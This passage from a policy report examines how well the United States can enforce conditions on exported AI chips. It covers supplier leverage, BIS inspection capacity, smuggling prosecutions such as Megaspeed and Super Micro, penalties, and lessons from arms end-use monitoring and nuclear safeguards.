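During the F-35 controversy, a spokesman for Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors, told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was more than a rumour. He offered no proof, and his company supplies the radar for a rival jet. But he added that the United States could ground the aircraft more easily by withholding its mission-planning system. The F-35 also needs American software updates, threat data and spare parts. Even without a kill switch, an air force would have trouble flying the jets for long against American wishes.

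AI chips are less dependent than fighter jets, because an operator can keep running the software it already has.

| What the supplier withholds | In the first weeks | After a few years |
|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware updates | Chips keep working | Security flaws go unrepaired, and new AI software may stop supporting the old versions |
| Repairs and spare parts | Only chips that fail are lost | The number of working chips falls |
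| Later shipments | No change | Competitors have faster chips |
| A permit the chips need | Chips stop or slow down when it expires | Chips stay stopped or slowed |

Meta's record gives a rough idea of how fast a data centre would shrink without repairs. It blamed faulty processors or their memory for 220 of the interruptions. If every one of those had meant a dead chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its processors a year. The true rate was surely lower, since technicians can restart or repair many of them. For an operator that starts with 35,000 chips:

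chips left after 4 years = 35,000 × (1 − yearly loss)^4

At 9 per cent a year, about 24,000 would be left, and at 3 per cent, about 31,000. Refusing a kill switch therefore gives a recipient years to negotiate or find another supplier, which may be all the independence a hospital or tax office needs. It helps a company trying to train leading models much less, because one B300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H200 and the next generation will be faster again.

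Suppliers have withheld servicing and deliveries before. In October 2022, after new American controls on chipmaking, equipment companies withdrew staff who serviced machines at YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker. YMTC kept its factory running and bought more Chinese equipment. In July 2019, the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system. Turkey had already paid about $1.4 billion, according to its president. The United States kept the jets it had built for Turkey.

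Nvidia has recently used its control over future supply to change what its customers do. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it told foreign cloud providers in November 2026 to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue from outside China. Providers expected to lose business as a result. Nvidia could apply this pressure without a remote switch because the providers wanted to keep buying its chips.

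### Buying from China instead

A recipient could reduce this dependence by buying Chinese chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend processors, as China itself is trying to do. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*, reported in July that Chinese companies were moving more of their spending to domestic suppliers. In November, experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) predicted that American pressure could speed up this shift. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in making that prediction, but Li's report supports the claim that spending is shifting.

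The same companies still wanted more than 400,000 H200s that summer, if 200,000 was less than half of their requests. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) points to CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Developers have written years of software for it, and a company that changes chips has to adapt and retest that code. Even so, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not let them in, as CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) also reported. China was willing to go without computing power that its companies had asked for, which would be much harder for a smaller country with no chip industry.

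Buyers of Chinese chips can still break American law. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend processors anywhere in the world could violate the EAR, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. China's Ministry of Commerce responded that anyone who helped enforce the warning might break Chinese law. Within a week of the American warning, a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 Ascend processors. Her office withdrew the statement a day later without explanation.

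A buyer of Ascend chips would also depend on Huawei for updates, repairs and later shipments, and China has restricted exports during disputes. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some car factories in Europe and Japan had to stop work. An operator that installed both American and Chinese chips could survive the loss of either, but it would have to maintain two sets of software and satisfy two governments.

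## How well can the United States enforce the terms?

Most buyers would refuse a kill switch, so enforcement depends on officials finding and punishing breaches. BIS has more money and more officers than it had two years ago, but it is still small relative to the trade it polices. Its penalties work best on companies that still want something from the United States.

### Officers, checks and data centres

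In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers posted abroad made about 88 per cent of them. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, as Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported, so each made about 135 checks in the year:

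1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 12 ≈ 135

That is also about one officer for every six countries, though agents based in the United States cover some of them. The officers were also unevenly spread. When BIS had officers in nine foreign locations, a single officer covered Australia and all of South-East Asia, the region at the centre of AI chip smuggling, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, the head of the agency told Congress (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

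BIS gives the total number of checks but not how many concerned AI chips. There is also no public list of the foreign data centres that hold controlled chips, so outsiders can't work out what share BIS has visited. Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects give a rough sense of scale. Visiting each once a year would take up most of one officer's time at the 2025 pace, though some are unbuilt and many may hold no controlled chips.

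A thorough inspection also takes longer than an ordinary check. Reading a sample of 300 serial numbers takes one person about 25 hours, so five working days per site is a reasonable allowance once records and travel are included. For two inspections a year at each of 100 large data centres, BIS would need:

100 × 2 × 5 = 1,000 working days

Four or five full-time officers could do that. BIS could therefore inspect the large sites it already knows about, if it put AI chips ahead of other goods and the host governments agreed. The shortage of officers matters more for buyers that BIS doesn't know about, such as a trading company with a rented office and a warehouse.

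Very few checks take place early enough to stop a shipment. Of the 1,840 checks, 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 565 for each of those 54 checks.

BIS as a whole had about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, judging by figures from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The 35,000 processors in the earlier example, at $50,000 each, would cost more than seven times as much. BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog.

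It is harder to establish how many people have left BIS since then. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff. But that figure covers the whole department, and Warren asked how many of the departures were from BIS. BIS itself reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel during 2026.

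### What BIS does with the results

A check is of little use if nobody acts on it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined all 642 checks that BIS opened on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. BIS managers learned from the auditors that staff had left 99 of these checks open in the computer system for months or years, and that 23 of those 99 had never taken place.

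The 23 missed checks concerned goods worth about $1.75 million in total, enough for only 35 processors at $50,000 each. They are evidence of poor management rather than a large loss of chips. The other 76 may have done more harm. In 13 cases, staff had not put Chinese parties with bad or inconclusive results on an internal watch list, so BIS could have handled their next licence application without extra scrutiny.

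In fiscal year 2024, BIS made 174 checks in China and Hong Kong, or about one for every 10,000 exports. That ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most American exports are goods such as soybeans that don't need to be checked. BIS raised the same objection when auditors used a similar comparison in a study of Russia and Belarus.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that analysts chose targets by searching millions of shipping records by hand. One analyst looked back 12 months and another up to five years. For seven of the 157 checks that the auditors reviewed, BIS could find no supporting documents, not even the officer's trip report. BIS also took 706 days to add one company to the watch list.

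BIS replied that the checks aimed at Russia and Belarus worked, because almost 20 per cent had an unfavourable result for the company. That figure includes checks that were inconclusive. Officers found signs of a breach in 38 of 676 checks, or about 6 per cent, and could not reach a conclusion in another 94. The results suggest that the analysts were choosing suspicious companies, but they don't show how many such companies the analysts missed.

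### Megaspeed

Nvidia approved Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, as a partner within four days of Megaspeed's creation in 2023, and the company became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia servers at $4.6 billion or more. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was mostly lawful before the November 2026 rule. American investigators are examining whether it also sent chips to China, which would generally have needed a licence.

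A joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official chronology of the Megaspeed investigation. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over as lead investigator.

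The statement does not describe Megaspeed's export papers, count the chips or report what the agents found on their visit. Journalists have reported some of this information. In a letter asking for an investigation, Senator Cotton (2025) summarised a New York Times report that Megaspeed had bought chips through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under American sanctions, and that American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. The unopened boxes raise the question of why the company bought the chips, but their presence in Malaysia shows that those chips had not gone to China.

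Nvidia's "no sell" list did not stop Megaspeed from getting its chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's finding that the imports continued after Nvidia said it had cut Megaspeed off. At $50,000 each, $787m would buy about 15,700 processors. The chips could have come from server makers or dealers, since a private list binds only the company that keeps it. If BIS had put Megaspeed on the Entity List in June 2025, every exporter would have had to stop or get a licence. The joint statement does not mention such a listing.

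Singapore investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and Huang left in August 2025.

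No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). On 28 November Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. If the report is right, chips that needed a licence for China reached Shanghai, but the link to Huang does not establish that Megaspeed supplied them. Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for its restricted processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

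Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and BIS released its rule on remote access within days. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably hastened the rule but can't be its only cause, because a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule had been under White House review in February.

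### Servers through South-East Asia, and a guilty plea in Texas

The largest American prosecution over AI chips concerns servers made by Super Micro, a California company. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder who sat on its board, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through front companies in South-East Asia. At $50,000 per chip, that would be around 50,000 chips. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, does not explain in its annual report how the alleged scheme was discovered.

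According to the prosecutors, a South-East Asian company posed as the end user when it placed the orders, backed by false documents. When the manufacturer's auditors came to inspect the servers, the conspirators allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas. If so, a physical count failed to reveal that the real servers were missing. A cryptographically signed reply from each chip would have exposed the replicas, because they have no secret key to sign with.

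In a smaller case in Texas, a company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, the Justice Department announced that December. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 processors, or roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. They falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and their destination, and money for the purchases came from China. Investigators in the wider case seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, and could take the hardware because it was still in the United States.

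American authorities find large chip smuggling schemes, though often after much of the hardware has gone. By mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. Tom's Hardware also reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 processors at eight per server. Cotton's letter cites an estimate that a billion dollars' worth of controlled chips reached China in three months of 2025. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power, but much of the remote access broke no rule at the time.

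### What each penalty can reach

| Penalty | Effect on a foreign operator | Effect on a recipient government |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | Strong if it has American assets or wants to keep buying; otherwise hard to collect | None |
| Prosecution | Depends on arrest or extradition | None in practice |
| Denial order, which bars a party from dealing in goods under the EAR | Cuts off lawful suppliers and repairers | None directly |
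| Entity List | Makes suppliers obtain a licence that BIS often refuses | Can cover a particular ministry or agency |
| Revoking a licence | Stops chips that have not arrived | Delays projects it may be relying on |
| Refusing later shipments, or tightening the rules for the country | Stops expansion | The main penalty it would feel |

The law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction or about $375,000, whichever is greater. BIS imposed the maximum in February 2026, when it fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252 million for exports to a listed company. A criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation.

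Whether such fines deter anyone depends on how often BIS catches people. Suppose that a dealer makes a profit of $2 million by diverting $10 million of chips. The maximum civil fine is $20 million, so on average the fine outweighs the profit only if the dealer has more than a 10 per cent chance of paying it:

$2 million ÷ $20 million = 10%

An established American manufacturer might well face those odds, and the threat of prison further deters its executives. But a shell company with no assets can dissolve before it is fined. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, said the financial penalties in the 2018 Act "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors", Lokmat Times reported.

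Total penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But one company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties, and the other $13 million is close to the $10 million that BIS imposed the year before. The agency's 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025 don't measure chip enforcement either, since they include convictions for sending guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela.

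Slow investigations also help offenders. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General noted that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, while the government legally has only five years to bring one. An operator that diverted new processors in 2026 could use them for most of their commercial life before being fined.

None of the penalties brings back an installed chip. BIS made 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025, but its agents have no power to take a server out of a foreign building. They would have to ask the host state, which might help if the operator had also broken local law. Singapore's police, for example, might have helped if they had found a fraud. If the chips are in Shanghai, China has no reason to send them back. BIS can make it unlawful to repair them, but according to Cotton's letter, smuggled chips are so common in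 China that a cottage industry has grown up to service them. Cutting off updates and spare parts therefore works slowly, if at all.

Even the Entity List does not fully keep chips from restricted buyers. In November, Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that institutions already under restrictions had obtained them. The Washington think tank FDD (2026), citing a New York Times investigation of procurement documents, wrote that the Chinese military had kept buying Nvidia chips after the controls began.

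### Would the United States punish a partner?

A supplier government that finds a breach may still decide not to act, because it wants the sale, the investment or the alliance. The clearest evidence that such interests influence American decisions is the July 2026 rule for the UAE. In the Federal Register notice, BIS cited the country's military help and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. BIS also cited the UAE's own export controls, so the rule did not rest only on investment and military help, but the notice does not mention any audit of whether G42 had kept its earlier promises.

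The government has also held back from restricting Chinese companies. Warren's letter cites a Reuters report that officials had declined to put more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, although others in government had flagged them as security risks. In November 2025, after a trade truce with Beijing, BIS suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed parties. Axios had reported five months earlier that export controls had become part of the trade negotiations.

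Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and she was not always careful in her letter. She wrote that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, but later asked why there had been only four additions in 2026. She also compared the average licence processing time of 62 days in 2025 with 38 days in 2023, but BIS reports 60 days for 2024, so most of the slowdown came before President Trump returned to office. The reported decision on the 100 companies is more serious and does not depend on her figures.

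The Megaspeed case shows how difficult it is to prove favouritism, because the sequence of events is consistent with both pressure from Nvidia and ordinary procedure. Grunewald relays a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials investigating the company, and that the Justice Department took over afterwards. Public Citizen's *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* blames the department. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has also challenged the department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed. But agencies often pause a civil inquiry so that it doesn't interfere with a criminal one, and a criminal case is the greater threat to a company.

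However, the United States has sometimes acted against important companies and friendly countries. BIS gave Applied Materials, one of the most important American technology companies, the largest fine the law allowed. In 2025 the government withdrew validated status from the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK hynix, although South Korea is an ally that has promised large investments in the United States. The November 2026 rule imposed licence requirements on Singapore, Thailand and other friendly countries, and BIS released it shortly before President Trump was due to meet President Xi (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*). The United States also expelled Turkey, a NATO member, from the F-35 programme after Turkey had paid for jets.

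On balance, the evidence suggests that the United States punishes companies, including its own, and makes trade harder for friendly countries. But it has wide discretion over when and whom to punish, and uses it for purposes unrelated to the breach. In May 2025, BIS announced in a press release that it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO later decided that the announcement was itself a rule that should have gone to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but BIS did not resume enforcement.

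The United States has not publicly found that a recipient government broke a promise about AI chips, so no public case yet tests the claim directly. If it found that the UAE had broken one, cutting off chip exports entirely would also hurt Microsoft, Oracle and the other American companies building there. Officials would be more likely to take a smaller step, such as letting G42's listing expire in April 2027, which would be politically easier because BIS would not have to act.

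The Commerce Department also has two conflicting jobs, promoting American exports through one agency and policing them through another, BIS. In fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the export promotion agency about $582 million, two and a half times what it gave BIS.

### What better enforcement would cost

Kessler told Congress that BIS's enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle and were "spread too thin". He asked for the largest increase in their history.

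| | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | not given | 299 | 669 |
| Officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The request comes to about $484,000 for each new position ($179 million ÷ 370). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the largest item, $151.9 million, would pay for 290 agents and their support staff, including the new posts abroad, and that 57 analysts would help choose targets. A separate $11.7 million would pay for 38 engineers and technical experts. If BIS kept to 73 countries, 65 officials would be almost one per country.

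Congress seems willing to fund much of this. The House bill would give BIS as a whole $450 million, the full request, and the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal year 2025, enforcement cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. That income is less than the new budget but well over the old one. The $252 million Applied Materials fine alone would more than cover the $179 million increase that Kessler requested. But income that depends on one or two large cases is hard to predict. It is also a poor measure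 of success, because an agency that prevented every diversion would collect nothing.

ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, backed the request in a letter to Congress and also asked for better computer systems. Heritage, which is usually sceptical of federal spending, agrees that the systems need improving. Some of them date from 2006 and 2008. The inspector general recommended studying the cost of automated targeting. BIS refused, saying it was already working on such tools and would introduce them when it had the money, so there is still no public estimate of the cost.

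Some improvements would cost little. Peters has supported extending the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, and said the administration would work with Congress on higher fines. Both changes would work better against established companies than against shell companies. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General wants supervisors to track each check until it is closed, and BIS has agreed.

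Experts disagree about how useful technology built into the chips would be for enforcement. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, said that such features would produce many false alarms for officials to investigate, and that better paperwork and more end-use checks were more realistic, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). In the CSET researchers' simulations, however, ping checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. The replica servers in the Super Micro indictment are also a reason not to rely on paperwork and visits alone. But Dunlap is right that someone must investigate every alarm, so location checks would strengthen the case for more staff.

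Nobody has worked out how many staff would be enough. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and set its staffing needs one budget at a time. In 2026 the inspector general asked BIS to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check each year. BIS declined because it thought an "arbitrary number" would push officers to rush. That is a reasonable worry about quotas, but BIS's refusal leaves Congress to decide whether to pay for 65 officials abroad without knowing how many data centres they would visit.

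## What do arms sales and nuclear trade show about inspection terms?

BIS publishes almost nothing about its checks on AI chips. There is better evidence on how well inspection terms work for weapons and nuclear equipment, which the United States has monitored abroad for decades. Governments that buy these goods agree to much firmer terms than any published for chips, and American auditors have examined the arms checks in detail.

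### Golden Sentry: arms sold by the US government

A foreign government that buys weapons from the US government signs a letter of offer and acceptance. According to DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter in the manual of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the buyer promises to use the weapons only for their intended purpose, protect them about as well as the United States would, and let American representatives observe how it uses them. Because the buyer is the host government, its signature also gives inspectors permission to enter the country, which a data centre operator could not give.

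The Defense Department checks these promises through its Golden Sentry programme, mostly using staff at American embassies. Routine monitoring applies to nearly all the weapons but is light. Staff must record at least one observation a quarter, and they usually make it while visiting a base for another reason. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that one official noticed markings on American vehicles that suggested the partner had passed them to an unauthorised unit.

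Enhanced monitoring covers weapons that contain critical technology or encryption, or that a thief could easily carry and hide, such as shoulder-fired missiles. The department records their serial numbers before shipment. With a few exceptions, it must also certify the storage site before weapons can go there. Every year, embassy staff inspect the site's security and check every weapon by serial number.

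For the hypothetical shipment of 35,000 chips, a full count at five minutes a chip would take one person about 73 working weeks:

35,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 2,917 hours

A random sample of 300 takes 25 hours. Inspectors who do a full count don't need to hide which items they will check, and Golden Sentry does little to surprise hosts. When the agency sends a team from Washington to assess a country's compliance, embassy staff and the host agree at least 15 days ahead on which items the team will see at each site. If the agency suspects a breach, it can order a special assessment at shorter notice.

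### Consent to retransfer

The buyer also needs written consent from the State Department before it gives the weapons to anyone else, scraps them or changes their use. To transfer them, it must say what it wants to transfer, to whom and why, and enclose assurances from the new recipient. These must bind the recipient's entire government, so they usually come from its foreign ministry. Congress generally gets 30 days to object to transfers of major equipment that originally cost $14 million or more, or $25 million or more if the recipient is a NATO member or one of five other close partners. If AI chips cost $50,000 each, 280 of them would cost $14 million.

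If the new recipient is a private company, the State Department asks for assurances from both the company and the government with legal authority over it. This would suit AI chips well, because most recipients are companies. Malaysia, for example, could countersign a Malaysian data centre operator's assurances.

### Blue Lantern: arms sold by companies

American companies also sell weapons abroad directly, under State Department licences. The State Department's *End-use monitoring* regulation subjects all these exports to a second programme, Blue Lantern. It works much like BIS's end-use checks, and officials can verify a buyer before issuing a licence, before shipment or after delivery.

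In fiscal year 2025, the State Department began checks on more than 390 export authorisations or applications in 82 countries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That is about a fifth of the number of checks BIS completed that year. The State Department closed more than 350 cases, 27 per cent of them with an unfavourable result, down from more than a third the year before. Since officials choose cases that look doubtful, these rates are weak evidence about arms buyers in general.

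Refusal to cooperate was the most common reason for an unfavourable result, with 55 cases, up from 32. In another 20 cases, officials could not confirm that the foreign party had ordered or received the goods. Only five involved a lack of secure storage. After an unfavourable result, the State Department may deny the licence, remove the party from it, add the party to a watch list of about 295,000 names, or refer the case to its compliance office. A company that refuses a visit can therefore lose the sale even without proof of diversion.

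### Ukraine and Israel

Golden Sentry's annual counts fell behind in both countries. The Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (DoD OIG, 2024) found that serial-number inventories were overdue in June 2023 for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in sensitive weapons supplied to Ukraine, or 59 per cent. It also found that embassy staff had been unable to count all new arrivals within 90 days and that the department's database was inaccurate.

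The position then improved quickly. DoD OIG's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) reports that compliance with the inventory rules rose from 40 to 88 per cent between June 2023 and May 2024, while the number of weapons grew by 81 per cent. If the rate counts weapons rather than their value, then for every 100 weapons in Ukraine at the start:

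overdue in June 2023 = 100 × 60% = 60

overdue in May 2024 = 181 × 12% ≈ 22

The inspector general credited better procedures at the supply hubs, the listing of serial numbers before shipment, and quarterly reports from the Ukrainian armed forces. Some of the 88 per cent therefore presumably comes from Ukrainian counts that no American saw. The agency's manual allows partners to do their own counts in war zones if they first sign a plan for doing so. Staff then enter the results as "Observed by Partner Nation" to distinguish them from American inspections. BIS could usefully mark an operator's own chip counts in the same way.

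The United States still had trouble tracking weapons that reached Ukraine through other countries. Defense One (2024) reported GAO's finding that the State Department approved these transfers in 12 days on average, but that Defense Department officials often didn't know about them until the weapons arrived at the Ukrainian border, if then. A rule requiring consent for transfers gives inspectors a complete list only if the office that approves the transfers reports them to the office that tracks the weapons.

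US monitoring of weapons in Israel got worse after the war in Gaza began, according to Noury's (2025) account of DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025). The Department of Defense had records for 69 per cent of the weapons under enhanced monitoring before the war, but only 44 per cent in November 2024. Officials also could not track 42 deliveries, containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already sent much of the equipment into action. The inspector general blamed staff shortages as well as the fighting.

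Most data centres are much easier to visit than a front line. But the staff shortages could easily recur with chip exports, because deliveries can multiply within months, while a government takes years to hire and train inspectors.

### What happens after a breach

The Arms Export Control Act includes a penalty for governments, which the rules on chip assurances lack. If the President or Congress determines that a country has substantially broken the Act's terms, the country loses its eligibility for further sales and deliveries until the President finds that the breach has ended and accepts assurances that it won't recur. The President can allow some sales to continue by certifying that a cut-off would significantly harm American security, unless Congress overrides the certification by joint resolution.

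The best-known use of this kind of penalty was against Turkey, which used American weapons when it invaded Cyprus in 1974. Congress imposed an arms embargo the following February, showing that the United States would punish an ally. Turkey responded by halting operations at American bases on its territory, which was a serious loss for the United States. Turkish troops were still in Cyprus when the United States lifted the embargo in 1978.

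Lesser breaches seldom reach that stage. GAO examined the Defense Department's list of possible violations as of February 2025 and found that 53 of the 158 incidents were still open. The State Department had known about 23 of those for more than three years. The list gave no finding for 43 of the 105 closed cases. In one, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile whose serial number was on file, and the official responsible told GAO he had not investigated.

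GAO looked more closely at 12 incidents, each involving a different partner. While the State Department was investigating them, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those partners. An investigation does not prove a breach, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. But the State Department could document its conclusions for only two of the 12, so the officials approving the sales could not have known much about the findings.

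In a separate case, the State Department confirmed that a partner had transferred American equipment without permission. The department then paused security assistance to that country and moved millions of dollars in planned aid elsewhere. Another partner moved American fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved. GAO mentions a letter to that government but no further penalty. Since 2019 the State Department has told Congress of only three violations.

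The records also show why some breaches go unreported. A Defense Department official told GAO that embassy staff might not report badly stored night-vision equipment for fear of upsetting relations with the host country. The same staff arrange arms sales and check on them, whereas BIS's export control officers do not arrange sales.

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry checks have been weakest at detecting misuse. GAO reported in 2022 that Guatemalan authorities had in one case used jeeps supplied by the United States to intimidate American embassy officials. Counting the jeeps would not have revealed this, because none were missing. GAO found that the department had not designed its checks to show whether partners used equipment for unauthorised purposes.

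Unclear terms make misuse even harder to punish. In one of the 12 cases, American officials suspected that a partner was using an aircraft for an unauthorised purpose. The State Department concluded that there was no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. A chip agreement that bans "military use" without specifying whether that includes, for example, logistics software for an army could lead to the same result.

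### What a nuclear cooperation agreement requires

Nuclear trade starts with the government's promise and comes to the exporter's licence afterwards. Before an American company can export a reactor or its fuel, the United States must generally have a cooperation agreement with the other country under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, list what the law requires of countries that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states:

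- **Safeguards.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, must be able to verify all the country's peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards, meaning the accounting and inspections used to detect diversion, must continue on American material and equipment in perpetuity.
- **Use.** The country may not use anything it receives for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose, and must protect the material from theft.
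- **Consent.** It needs American approval to pass material on, to enrich it (raise the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction), or to reprocess it (extract plutonium from used fuel). It also needs approval to store plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
- **Return.** The United States may demand its material and equipment back if the country explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

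The President can exempt an agreement from any of these conditions, but Congress must then vote to approve that agreement. Other agreements take effect after a review period unless Congress passes a law to block them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to license the exports.

The phrase "in perpetuity" protects the United States against changes in its own policy, such as the July 2026 rule that probably ended G42's reporting duties.

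The ban on any nuclear explosive also reflects an earlier failure. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that contained American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. Congress tightened the law four years later.

The right of return may be less useful than it appears. Nobody can ship back a working power reactor, and a government that has just tested a nuclear bomb is unlikely to hand over its plutonium. The right does give the United States a legal claim and a reason to stop further supplies. Chips would be easier to return, since technicians can unplug a server and fly it out, but a similar clause for them would still depend on the recipient's cooperation.

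### Who inspects nuclear sites

The IAEA, not American officials, normally carries out these inspections, under an agreement that the recipient country has signed with the agency. The model text that Kerr and Nikitin quote gives the agency a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. A government can accept IAEA inspectors without appearing to submit to the United States, because most other countries have accepted them too. No such international body exists for AI chips, so the inspectors have to come from BIS or a private firm.

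IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. The basic calculation resembles the one for chips:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

But nuclear material is often a powder or a liquid, which inspectors have to measure rather than count. If a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a first bomb. Chips are much easier to inspect in this respect, because inspectors can count them.

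Inspectors can also use the 8 kg figure to work out how often they must visit, and how carefully they must measure, to detect a loss of that size in time. Governments have no agreed equivalent for AI chips. The closest is the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule, or 758 H200s, but BIS wrote it for cloud customers and has not said that its inspectors should be able to detect a loss of that size.

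Inspectors can also miss a site that nobody has told them about. Iraq worked secretly on nuclear weapons in the 1980s while the IAEA regularly inspected its declared facilities. The agency then developed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and wider access to look for undeclared activity. A BIS inspector who visits only the data centres on a licence would similarly miss smuggled chips, since smugglers would install them elsewhere.

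When a country breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council but can't force it to comply. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, though the expulsion gave other governments nearly four years' warning.

### The Saudi nuclear agreement of 2026
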